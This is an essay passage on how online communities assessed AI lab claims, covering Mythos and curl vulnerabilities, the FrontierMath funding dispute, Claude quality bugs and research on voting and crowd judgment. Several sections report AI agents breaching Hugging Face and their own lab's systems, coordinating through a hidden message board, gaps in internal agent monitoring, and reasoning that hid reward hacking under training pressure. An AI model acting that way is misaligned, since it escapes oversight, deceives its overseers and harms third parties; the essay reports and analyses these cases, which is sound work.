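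The next release came with ten more CVEs. The one after that, in October, fixed 22, which Stenberg (2026) had announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. One of them was curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023. It could in theory let an attacker who controlled a server run code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it, although Stenberg thought a crash was far more likely.

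An Anthropic employee found that memory-handling flaw in September, using OSS Scanner, the company's new service for checking open-source projects. The May report had covered the same part of curl and found no flaws of this type. If the mistake was already in the code in May, Mythos missed it.

In November, the scanner sent curl another 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, all low severity, and judged another 36 to be ordinary bugs. By then, they had also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Anthropic doesn't officially say which model the scanner uses, so we can't tell whether Mythos produced the serious find or the weak ones.

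By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, which makes Mythos hype under the commenter's rule. The count also undermines one defense of Mythos, that it found so little because there was almost nothing left to find. In June, Epoch AI had suggested that earlier tools seemed to have found everything in curl that Mythos could have, but that now looks less likely.

But the rule was too simple. Many people searched curl for months with different tools, some of them newer than Mythos. Their dozens of later discoveries don't show that any one earlier tool would have done better than Mythos in a single scan, and they provide no evidence about exploits.

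### Why one codebase misled people

Curl was an attractive test because Stenberg had no stake in Anthropic's success, knew the code extremely well and gave exact numbers. But he measured only part of what Anthropic claimed, so readers could trust his report completely and still draw the wrong conclusion. He counted the vulnerabilities Mythos found, while the larger advance was in turning vulnerabilities into attacks, which is hard to test on a project with few serious flaws.

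The order of the scans also matters. Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Suppose a program has 100 bugs, and two scanners each find 80 percent of the bugs present when they run. The first finds 80, and after those are fixed, the second finds 16 of the remaining 20. Someone who compared only the totals would think the first scanner was five times better. Stenberg himself wrote that the earlier tools had many more and easier bugs to find.

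A single scan can also miss a great deal by chance. If each run of a model has probability $q$ of finding a particular flaw, and the runs are independent, the chance of finding it at least once in $n$ runs is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If each run has a probability of $q = 0.003$ of finding the flaw, one run will almost certainly miss it, but 1,000 runs will find it about 95 percent of the time. Anthropic ran Mythos on OpenBSD about 1,000 times, for just under $20,000. Stenberg's post doesn't give a budget for the curl scan, so readers can't tell from it whether Mythos was bad at finding these flaws or hadn't searched for long.

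The Firefox result could mislead people in the opposite direction, because someone who knew only about the 271 flaws would expect Mythos to find hundreds in any large program. Firefox is enormous, and judging by the totals, Mozilla had been using AI to search it for a much shorter time. The two results suggest that the number of flaws a model finds depends heavily on how many people have already fixed.

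### Scoring the claims

These scores use the evidence available in early December 2026.

| Claim | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The announcement was nothing but marketing | Refuted | Outside tests and thousands of real vulnerabilities |
| Mythos was a leap in finding flaws | Partly supported | Very good results, but perhaps due largely to more spending |
| Older or smaller models find the same bugs | Partly supported | True of some flaws, but weaker models raise more false alarms and build far fewer exploits |
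| GPT-5.5 is as good | Partly supported | True of an early version of Mythos, but not of the one partners received |
| A shortage of computing power was the real reason for holding it back | Untestable | Depends on Anthropic's private capacity and deliberations |
| Building exploits was the real advance | Supported | 181 Firefox exploits to 2, and about seven months ahead of trend |
| Mythos was an early superintelligence | Refuted | It failed most attempts at a simulated attack on an undefended network |

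Whether the forums were right to call the announcement marketing depends on the wording. Anthropic could have expected the announcement to help sales, and Stenberg's phrase "primarily marketing" allows for a real improvement. The evidence refutes only the stronger claim, common on the day, that the announcement had no substance.

Anthropic's later behavior gives a little evidence about whether it restricted access because it was short of computing power. In May, it said no company had safeguards strong enough to release such a model safely. In October, it began offering its most capable models with fewer blocks on hacking to security professionals who qualified. A company worried about misuse would restrict access in this way, but Anthropic might also have been short of computing power in April, and the commenter had no way to know which reason mattered more.

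We can't infer from the table how often forums are right, because it covers only one announcement, and an unusual one in that outsiders got to test the model within weeks. The claims also overlap, and someone else might have divided them differently. Even if they were five independent claims and two were right, the 95 percent confidence interval for the forums' accuracy would run from about 5 to 85 percent. The table also doesn't show how many people believed each claim. On the first day, someone on Hacker News identified the importance of exploits, but a reader new to the subject would have had trouble picking out that comment.

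### Did anyone change their mind?

AISI made the clearest public revision. It had reported 3 successes in 10 for Mythos, and when it received a newer version, it published the better result and explained why the numbers differed. Anyone who had cited the first result could have updated their view the same day.

Stenberg had already changed his mind about AI-written security reports in general. For years he had complained about worthless ones, and their volume contributed to curl ending its cash rewards for bugs. By this autumn he was telling people who wanted him to ignore "the slop" that it had practically disappeared since the spring, and that the reports were now mostly accurate, although much too long. He did not revisit his May comments about Mythos in his posts about the high-severity flaw and the November scan. He had little reason to, since the scanner's model is unknown and he called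 the severity of the November findings trivial.

The original Hacker News threads closed after two weeks, so commenters could not go back and revise their views there. One commenter proposed a fair test of their own view, which was to wait 6 to 12 months and see what else turned up in curl. By the six-month mark, the thread had been closed for more than five months.

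## Which lab failures have online communities caught, and which could they not see?

Anthropic told people what Mythos could do, which gave commenters specific claims to test. But labs seldom announce their failures, so someone has to notice them first. A community deserves credit for catching a failure only if its members raised it before the company admitted it and later evidence showed they were right. By that standard, forum users have clearly caught a few failures, mostly ones visible in public documents or in a product they used every day.

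### Who paid for FrontierMath

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems from Epoch AI. Earlier models had solved no more than 2 percent, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI had not published the problems, and a Hacker News commenter had assured readers that only Epoch AI would run the test.

That same day, Epoch AI posted a fifth version of its paper, which thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The first four versions had not mentioned OpenAI. A LessWrong user pointed this out in January 2025 in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, which also drew on information from people close to the project. The mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements and been told not to email each other about the problems, but many did not know that OpenAI was involved. The user had heard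 second-hand that OpenAI could see the problems and answers.

Anyone could compare the versions of the paper in a few minutes, but the comparison did not prove everything the post's title claimed. One reader objected that "support" could mean many things besides money. Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu then confirmed the claim in the comments, saying that the organization had made a mistake, that its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that OpenAI had access to much but not all of the dataset. Fortune covered the dispute two days later in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025).

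Epoch AI published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it had the solutions to all but a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalizing. Epoch AI also acknowledged that the contract had never stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying.

A LessWrong commenter had already noticed that Besiroglu described the reserved problems as an existing safeguard, while Epoch AI's lead mathematician had written on Reddit that the team was still developing them. The fuller account supported the mathematician's version.

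Some commenters went further and suspected that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to. One person answered, "Get that agreement in writing," but a mathematician who had contributed problems asked how anyone would check whether OpenAI had kept to it. Nobody in the thread produced evidence that OpenAI had broken the agreement, and Epoch AI's lead mathematician personally believed the score was genuine.

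Others pointed out that, even without training on the problems, OpenAI could use its access to test many experimental models on them and pursue whichever approach scored best. Only people inside OpenAI could know whether this had happened. The thread exposed a conflict of interest and an undisclosed sponsor, but it did not show that OpenAI had misused the problems.

### When Claude got worse

Claude users have twice noticed that the product had deteriorated before Anthropic confirmed it. The first time was in August 2025, when some accused the company of secretly weakening its models to save money. On September 9, Anthropic admitted that bugs had lowered the quality of some answers but denied ever lowering quality on purpose (Willison, 2025).

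Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) followed on September 17 with a full explanation. The first bug appeared on August 5 and sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for an upcoming version that could handle longer inputs. It affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made it much more common, and it peaked at 16 percent two days later. The other two bugs interfered with word choice, and one sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

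Users who compared their results found that they conflicted, because someone whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have their follow-up messages sent there too. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one misdirected message.

Anthropic's own tests, including its safety evaluations, had missed the problem. Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Users were testing the model as they received it, which matters for safety claims because a lab can test a model thoroughly and then, through an ordinary engineering error, give people something slightly different.

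Complaints about Claude Code resumed in March 2026. According to Fortune (2026), a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the complaints to three changes. One, made on March 4, reduced how much reasoning Claude did by default, because long waits made the program look frozen. Anthropic reversed this change on April 7.

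On March 26, Anthropic introduced a feature meant to delete old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour. Until April 10, a bug made the feature delete reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept losing the reasons for what it was doing. On April 16, Anthropic instructed the model to keep its messages short. This made its code worse, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days later.

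The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of testing, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic credited users who had sent feedback or posted "specific, reproducible examples online". Anthropic publicly explained the bug 50 days after the first change, although it had started investigating in early March.

Users were right that something was wrong, but some wrongly thought Anthropic had weakened the model itself. The faults were in the software around it, as Willison (2026) pointed out. Programmers who called the model directly through Anthropic's API would have noticed nothing, because the changes did not affect the API. But Claude Code runs on the user's own computer, so a determined user could probably have recorded its requests and seen the old reasoning disappear.

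### Accusations that outran the evidence

A false alarm spread the same spring. In April 2026, a viral post claimed that a benchmark called BridgeBench had proved Claude Opus 4.6 was "nerfed", gamers' slang for weakened. The model's accuracy on a test of whether it makes things up had apparently fallen from 83.3 to 68.3 percent in a week.

The computer scientist Paul Calcraft called the comparison "incredibly bad science", according to BeInCrypto. The first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score fell only from 87.6 to 85.4 percent.

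Six tasks are far too few to measure a change like this. Suppose, for simplicity, that each task is either right or wrong and that the model's true accuracy was 68.3 percent all along. The chance of getting at least five out of six right, which would be a score of 83.3 percent or more, is

$$6 \times 0.683^5 \times 0.317 + 0.683^6 \approx 0.38$$

so a model that had not changed at all would look at least that good in the first test more than a third of the time.

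Thirty tasks would also be too few to detect the kind of harm Anthropic later confirmed. In one of its evaluations, the instruction to keep messages short caused a 3 percent drop. If a model's accuracy fell from 80 to 77 percent, a tester using new tasks for each run would need about 2,900 tasks per run to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5 percent significance level. Reusing the same tasks across runs would reduce that number.

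Claude Code did get worse that spring, but the BridgeBench comparison was not evidence of it. People who recognized that the comparison was flawed could easily have dismissed the valid complaints too.

The accusation that Anthropic weakens its models on purpose to save computing power also lacks support. Willison (2025) quoted the company's denial that it ever reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". Outsiders can't verify that denial, and complaints about bad answers can't settle the question, since secret cost-cutting and an accidental bug could both cause them. But some details fit a bug much better, such as Thai characters appearing in English answers, which doesn't save any money.

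The accusation that Anthropic intentionally degrades its models came closest to the truth in March 2026, when the company reduced Claude's default amount of reasoning. Its tests had already shown that the change would make Claude much faster but slightly less intelligent on most tasks, and it also wanted users' allowances to last longer. Anthropic explained the change inside the program and let people switch back. But it knowingly chose a somewhat weaker default, so its statement that it never intentionally degrades its models is accurate only if that doesn't count as degrading them.

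### Promises on the record

Anyone with the old wording of a promise can check whether a lab has changed it. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) recorded such a change in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that reports the model's tests and risks. A commitment about "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 now covered "all future frontier models". Anthropic said it had misquoted its original commitment, and readers can check this against the system card for Opus 4.5. Without that explanation, the edit could look like an attempt to quietly weaken the promise.

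Other changes are harder to excuse as corrections. A long EA Forum post accuses Anthropic of removing several commitments from its Responsible Scaling Policy without clearly acknowledging it. These included planning for pauses in development and defining each safety level before training models at the level below. Readers can check this accusation by comparing dated versions of the policy.

The post then concludes that Anthropic's real purpose is commercial and strategic. The documents can't establish that, because a company could publish exactly the same revision whether it dropped a rule to win a race or because the rule was unworkable.

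Readers can check even less when a promise was made in private. Dustin Moskovitz, the blogger Gwern Branwen and a former executive at the crypto exchange FTX all got the impression that Anthropic would avoid pushing the frontier of AI capabilities with its releases. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which by the company's own account did push the frontier. One commenter listed possible explanations, from listeners reading too much into Dario Amodei's words to Amodei lying to them. Because several people got the same impression, a misunderstanding by one listener is less likely, but readers can't tell which of the other explanations is right without a text or recording.

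Anthropic had offered departing employees severance terms that forbade them to criticize the company or to reveal that they had accepted this restriction. OpenAI's similar agreements became public in May 2024, but Anthropic did not address its own until July, when Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, raised the matter publicly. The forum provided a place to make the accusation, but its members could not have discovered the agreements by reading public documents, so someone who knew about them had to disclose them.

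Online communities can catch some lab failures just by reading carefully what labs publish. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on LessWrong, Cheng (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which presents some of the company's highest-priority goals, had no goal for alignment. Anyone can confirm this by reading the page, but the omission does not show that Anthropic has stopped working on alignment.

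### What outsiders could not have found

No forum discovered that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The break-in took place on July 9, 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's staff detected it in their own systems, largely with the help of AI, and announced it a week later in the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI identified its models as the source five days after the announcement.

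Forum users then had plenty to discuss, but the important facts kept coming from people with access to logs or to sources inside the company. *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days* (Smith, 2026) credits Reuters reporters with revealing on July 24 that OpenAI had not noticed the hacking for a week.

In August, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into its own systems before breaching Hugging Face, and had coordinated through a hidden message board. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) described how an outage on July 4 led OpenAI to investigate. Staff cleared the board, patched the flaw the agents had exploited and resumed training, believing they had fixed the problem. Within days, the agents had made another board by a different method. Even engineers who could inspect the system had underestimated the danger,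 and outsiders did not know there was a problem.

Forum users were more useful once they had a document to examine. After METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior at OpenAI's offices, LessWrong readers pointed out that the inquiry covered only one week and that the investigators could not query the model responsible for about 95 percent of the activity.

One reader wrote that the agents had "confabulated" a grader that would penalize them for finding an answer by an unintended route. Another explained that the public code for ExploitGym, the hacking test the agents were taking, included such a penalty, and the first reader withdrew the word. Other commenters said that OpenAI had locked the main model away to cover up research secrets, but they had no comparable way to check that claim.

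From July 21 to August 11, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research also tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents for misaligned behavior. Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that the two employees had access to OpenAI's internal code and documentation, and to the monitors' instructions and settings. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

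The testers wanted to estimate how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and whether an agent could disable or get around the monitoring. They found several gaps and described them in a 61-page internal report for OpenAI. ChatGPT users could not have noticed these gaps, because ChatGPT gives the same answers whether or not OpenAI properly monitors the agents working inside the company.

For now, the public has to rely on OpenAI's statement that it has patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards. METR, the independent group that found the flaws, has not evaluated the repairs, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026).

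Access can also produce evidence in a lab's favor. In a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic, a METR researcher found several new vulnerabilities in the company's monitoring and security systems. METR (2026) concluded that none of them severely undermined the major claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Forum users who had believed those claims were largely right, although they had no good way of knowing that at the time.

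Google published a finding that outsiders would have had at least as much trouble reaching. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes how the company analyzed an existing small training run to estimate what happens when training also acts on this reasoning.

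Cheng quoted the figures on LessWrong, bringing them to readers' attention. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26 percent, and the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

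If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how often the model hacked, every 100 hacks at the start had become 126 by the end. The number that the reasoning left out rose from about 11 to

$$126 \times 0.364 \approx 46$$

so someone who relied on the written reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating less when it was cheating more.

The run did not contribute to any production model, so nobody outside Google could have come across it. Outsiders also can't tell how many similar findings labs keep to themselves.

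### What makes a failure visible

A forum needs only one careful reader to catch a problem in a public document. Once somebody notices that OpenAI is missing from four versions of a paper and thanked in the fifth, everyone else can confirm it in minutes. A larger forum helps mainly because it is more likely to include such a reader.

It took more people to detect the faults in Claude. A language model's answers vary, so one bad answer is weak evidence of a fault. Users had to notice that many of them were having trouble at the same time, which is hard because some people are always complaining.

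Suppose a forum has 10,000 active users, and in an ordinary week each has a 2 percent chance of complaining that the model has got worse. The expected number of complaints is 200, with a standard deviation of 14, so a bug that caused another 100 would stand out clearly.

But the figure of 14 assumes that people complain independently. If a viral post can prompt 100 complaints, the same increase is much weaker evidence of a bug. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic struggled to distinguish the early reports from normal variation in feedback. An example that engineers can reproduce avoids this problem because its value as evidence doesn't depend on how many other people are complaining.

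Labs can also make outside testing harder, sometimes for good reasons. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it screened prompts for sensitive subjects such as hacking and biology, and Claude Code sent flagged prompts to a weaker model. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered, and a hobbyist who didn't know this could have published the weaker model's results as Fable 5's.

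Online communities have much less evidence about a lab's motives and internal practice. Users can't discover by experiment whether OpenAI used FrontierMath to help choose its research directions, or why Anthropic rewrote its policy. More commenters will produce more theories, but the theories will rest on the same few public facts until an insider, a reporter or an auditor adds to them.

We can't estimate from these cases what proportion of failures forums catch, because we only know about the failures that somebody found. But they give us some idea of how much to infer when nobody complains. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a product has a serious fault, and that users would notice such a fault nine times out of ten. If nobody complains, the probability falls to about 9 percent. If the possible fault is in a lab's internal monitoring, and outsiders would notice it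 only one time in 100, the lack of complaints lowers the probability only from 50 percent to 49.7 percent.

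## Do votes and argument move a crowd toward the truth?

Most safety claims are harder to settle than the question of who paid for FrontierMath, and readers who can't check a claim often go by what seems to be the prevailing view in the thread. A crowd can judge better than most of its members, but this depends on how they form their opinions and how the site combines them.

### What deliberation requires

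The philosopher Jürgen Habermas described an ideal discussion in which anyone may take part and make or question any claim, and only "the unforced force of the better argument" decides the outcome. No real discussion is like this, and Habermas meant it as a standard for judging real ones.

In *When the People Speak* (2009), the political scientist James Fishkin made the standard more practical by listing five conditions for good deliberation. Participants need accurate information, and each side has to answer the other's arguments. The group should include the main viewpoints found in the public. Participants should also weigh the arguments sincerely and judge them on their merits, regardless of who makes them.

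As with Goldman's copied endorsements, people also need to bring some independent information, or they can exchange reasons for hours without learning much.

Comment threads work quite well for exchanging reasons. Anyone can reply to the top comment, link to a source or point out a mistake, and thousands of people can read the correction. Threads are much worse at giving every argument a fair hearing, since even a good comment posted in the fifth hour starts beneath hundreds of others. They also attract people who already care about the subject, and nobody ensures that the main viewpoints are present. Commenters rarely announce that they have changed their minds, so readers can't easily tell whether anyone was willing to.

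### What one early vote can do

Several experiments have measured herding, which means voting or judging under the influence of earlier visible votes and opinions. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reported how 14,341 people, recruited mostly from a website for teenagers, chose among 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided them at random among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts.

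Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, so any differences between them had to come from chance and people influencing each other. In all eight worlds, downloads were more concentrated on a few hits than among people who chose alone, and the hits differed from world to world. Songs that people preferred when choosing alone rarely did badly, and songs they disliked rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The concentration of downloads and the differences between worlds were both greater when the page listed songs in order of popularity, as forums do with comments.

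If eight copies of Hacker News had discussed the Mythos announcement separately, they might well have ended up with different top comments. Readers see only the one discussion that took place, so they can easily assume that its top comment was bound to win.

Muchnik and colleagues (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested herding on a working news site. Over five months, they randomly gave some of 101,281 comments an artificial upvote or downvote. An artificial upvote made the next viewer 32 percent more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final rating by 25 percent on average. An artificial downvote attracted more downvotes, but also enough corrective upvotes that final ratings hardly changed.

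Taylor (2013), one of the researchers, says in the blog post *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that at least part of the fake votes' effect came from people changing their opinions. The votes also attracted attention, but the team found little evidence that they worked by drawing in people who tend to vote positively.

According to MIT News, herding also depended on the subject, appearing in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not on economics, information technology, "fun" or general news. A discussion of an AI lab can involve both business and information technology. Voters might judge a comment about a badly sealed test environment fairly independently but follow the crowd on whether the company's announcement was a stunt, though nobody seems to have tested this.

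In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) reported similar experiments on Reddit. Every two minutes from September 2013 to January 2014, their software picked a new post, gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing, and recorded its score four days later. Across 93,019 posts, a single upvote raised the average final score by 11 percent and a single downvote lowered it by 5 percent. Among 96,486 comments, an upvote made no clear difference to the average, but a downvote reduced it by 37 percent.

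Reddit users evidently did not upvote downvoted comments to correct the score, as users of the other site had. The most likely reason is that Reddit ranks comments by votes and by default shows only the top 200, so one early downvote can push a comment out of sight, and people can't correct a vote on a comment they never see. The other site listed comments by time, so a downvote didn't move them. Glenski and Weninger suggest this explanation but could not test it because they did not record where the comments appeared.

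The votes also had uneven effects, which the averages don't show. Most posts ended with a score of 2 or less whatever the researchers did. The upvote mattered most for the few posts that took off, making a post about 25 percent more likely to reach 2,000 points. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015), an earlier version of the work, gives a very rough estimate that only 0.25 percent of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they view. With so few people voting, the first few have a lot of influence over what everyone else reads.

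Hacker News readers can't see the scores of other people's comments, but early votes can still change the order of the comments and so determine which ones get read.

### Popular, good and true

*Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (Stoddard, 2015) found that scores reflect quality better than expected, although these experiments could make them seem mostly luck. Stoddard defined quality as the votes an article would get if the site showed every article to the same number of people, without displaying scores.

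To estimate this, Stoddard recorded the positions and votes of articles on Hacker News and several subreddits every ten minutes for two weeks in 2014. The basic model treats the votes that article $i$ receives in ten minutes as

$$\text{votes}_i \sim \text{Poisson}\left(e^{\,p + q_i}\right)$$

where $p$ depends on the article's position on the page and $q_i$ on the article itself. If two articles spend time in the same position and one collects votes twice as fast, the model attributes the difference to the article. The full version also adjusts for age and for the score on display. Stoddard tried the method on the music experiment, using the eight worlds to predict which songs people would download without seeing any counts, and it predicted their relative popularity well.

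The rank correlation between quality and final score was 0.80 on Hacker News, 0.54 to 0.75 on the subreddits, and 0.57 in the music experiment. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. Mediocre articles seldom became the most popular.

This applies only to articles that got some attention. About 5,000 stories were submitted to Hacker News in those two weeks, but only 1,500 reached the main ranking, and Stoddard had too little data to judge the rest. Luck matters a great deal at that stage. Among stories that entered the ranking with exactly three votes within half an hour of submission, those that happened to land on the first page finished with a median of 35 points, compared with 5 for those that landed on the second.

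Stoddard's measure of quality is also popularity with the distortions removed, which isn't the same as truth. The faulty BridgeBench comparison, for example, matched what many Claude users already suspected. If it would have won votes from any position on the page, Stoddard's model would rate it highly. A true correction explaining the problem with six-task samples might get a low rating because few people are interested in sampling error.

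The study also covered links to outside articles and left out posts that were mainly discussions. Nobody seems to have repeated it for comments, where most arguments about safety claims take place.

### How many opinions are in a thread?

The main Hacker News thread about Coxon's resignation had 766 comments after nine hours. How much evidence those comments provide about what informed people think depends on how similar the commenters' mistakes are.

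Suppose $n$ people each estimate some quantity, such as the probability that a safeguard will fail. Their errors each have variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two people's errors is $r$. The variance of the group's average is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)r\right]$$

An average of $m$ independent estimates would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the number of independent estimates that would be just as informative:

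$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

If each of the 766 comments were one person's estimate and $r$ were 0.05, the thread would contain the information of

$$\frac{766}{1 + 765 \times 0.05} \approx 20$$

independent people. The value of 0.05 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation in a thread like this. With $r = 0.01$ the answer would be about 89, and with $r = 0.2$ it would be 5.

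Adding more people hardly helps once their errors are correlated. With $r = 0.05$, a crowd of any size is equivalent to at most $1/0.05$, or 20, independent people, so a thread ten times as long would be barely more informative. A few people who had not read the thread, or who worked in a different field, could add more than several thousand new comments from the same crowd.

Hiding the votes would not make commenters independent, either. They may have read the same news report, used the same product or worked in the same industry. The formula also leaves out any error that everyone shares. If every commenter overestimates a risk by 10 percentage points, the average will be 10 points too high no matter how many people comment.

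Independence matters for yes-or-no questions too. The 18th-century mathematician Condorcet showed that if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. If each voter is right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right 67 percent of the time with 19 voters and 99.7 percent of the time with 765. But if a question misleads most people, so that each voter is right only 45 percent of the time, the majority of 765 independent voters is wrong 99.7 percent of the time.

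### Does it help to see other people's answers?

In a thread, people see what others think before they answer, and the evidence is mixed on whether this makes them more accurate. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) paid 144 students in Zurich for good estimates of facts about Switzerland, such as the number of murders in 2006. The students worked in groups of 12 and answered each question five times. Between attempts, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers or nothing, depending on the question.

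When students saw other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the group did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer often ended up near the edge of the narrower range of estimates, or outside it. The students still became more confident. An outsider might reasonably but wrongly take their agreement and confidence as a sign that they were right.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola got a more encouraging result in a 2017 experiment, which also appears in Becker's *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (2018). They recruited 1,360 people online for tasks such as guessing the number of candies in a jar. Most worked in groups of 40 and answered three times. Before each revision, they saw the average answer of the people they were connected to.

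In groups where everyone had the same number of connections, the error of the group's average fell by 10 percent and the average individual's error fell by 23 percent. The people who started closest to the truth tended to change their answers least, so the others moved toward them. Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect such an improvement.

Other groups had one member, chosen at random, with far more connections than anyone else, and they followed that person. When the central person's first answer pulled the group toward the truth, the error of the group's average answer fell by 43 percent. When it pulled the group away from the truth, the error rose by 19 percent. A forum thread is more like these groups, because nearly everyone reads the top comment but very few get as far as the two-hundredth.

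But equal influence isn't always best. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Equal influence worked better when first guesses were spread fairly evenly around the middle. When a few guesses were far too high, groups did better if some members had more influence, because a few extreme guesses can outweigh the rest in a simple average. Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive could easily have this problem. If nine people say 10 years and one says 500, the average is 59.

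*Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* reports similarly mixed results from more than 500,000 answers to 1,000 questions. Overall, the crowd did better than the average individual, but showing people others' answers sometimes caused herding and made the crowd less accurate.

Participants in most of this research gave numerical answers, whereas forums mostly argue about yes-or-no questions, such as whether a warning is marketing. *The Crowd Classification Problem* (Becker, Guilbeault and Smith, 2021) is therefore the closest match to a forum verdict. It reports 60 trials in which 20 people answered a factual question with two options, saw how the others had voted, and could then change their answers. One question was whether more or less than 60 percent of Americans think science and technology improve our lives.

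Groups that started with a correct majority became 9.3 percentage points more accurate on average, while groups that started with a wrong majority became 6.3 points less accurate. In one trial, 53 percent of people began with the wrong answer, a margin of only a person or two. By the end 74 percent had it, which looked like a solid consensus.

Majorities grow because people in the minority have more reason to switch than people who see that most others agree with them. If a quarter of a 40 percent minority switches and nobody else does, the majority grows from 60 to 70 percent, whether it is right or wrong. People with wrong answers were more likely to change them than people with right ones (21 percent versus 13 percent), but the difference was too small to correct the groups that started out wrong.

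Discussing numerical estimates before a vote doesn't always help. In an example from Becker and colleagues, a committee will reject a software project if it expects the cost to exceed $100,000. The true cost is below that. During discussion, the committee's average estimate improves from $132,500 to $120,000, but the share of members who wrongly vote against the project grows from 60 to 80 percent.

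A correct minority can still win if people give its members more weight. In the model that Becker and colleagues use, a 40 percent minority needs more than 1.5 times as much influence per person as the majority to win. Experts might have that much influence in a thread if readers knew who they were. On an anonymous site, the extra weight may go to whoever writes most confidently or comments first.

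### Groups that agree and groups that don't

In many of these experiments, people saw each other's answers but not the reasons for them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that sharing reasons often pushes a group further in the direction it already leaned, a result known as group polarization. In a group that mostly distrusts AI labs, members will think of, and therefore hear, more arguments against the labs than for them. People also want the group's approval, and they become more confident when others agree with them.

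Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie tested this in Colorado in 2005. They had about 60 people discuss a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups, each drawn from either mostly liberal Boulder or mostly conservative Colorado Springs. After the discussions, the Boulder groups were more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, even when people gave their opinions anonymously, and there was less disagreement within the groups.

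A group that polarizes may be moving toward the truth if it was already leaning the right way. But suppose LessWrong starts out more worried than r/singularity, and after both discuss a lab's warning, LessWrong becomes more worried and r/singularity less. At least one of them must have moved away from the truth, even if all their members argued honestly and read every reply.

Fishkin's deliberative polls show that discussion can also bring people closer together. The organizers survey a random sample of the public, give participants balanced briefing materials and put them in small moderated groups. Participants question experts from competing sides and then answer the survey again. In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing issues such as immigration and health care. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin et al., 2021) reported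 that Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals and came to dislike each other less.

People in the Colorado groups mostly agreed with each other and received no balanced briefing materials. A forum is closer to these groups, because its members choose to be there and its voters decide which arguments everyone sees.

A deliberative poll is also designed to measure what people would think after careful discussion, not whether they are right. It therefore suits questions about values, such as how much risk the public should accept from a new model. In 2023, Meta and Fishkin's group at Stanford held a similar forum on AI chatbots with about 1,500 people from four countries. Participants could reasonably decide how cautious a chatbot should be, but their votes would be weak evidence of whether its safeguards worked.

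### What changes minds on r/changemyview

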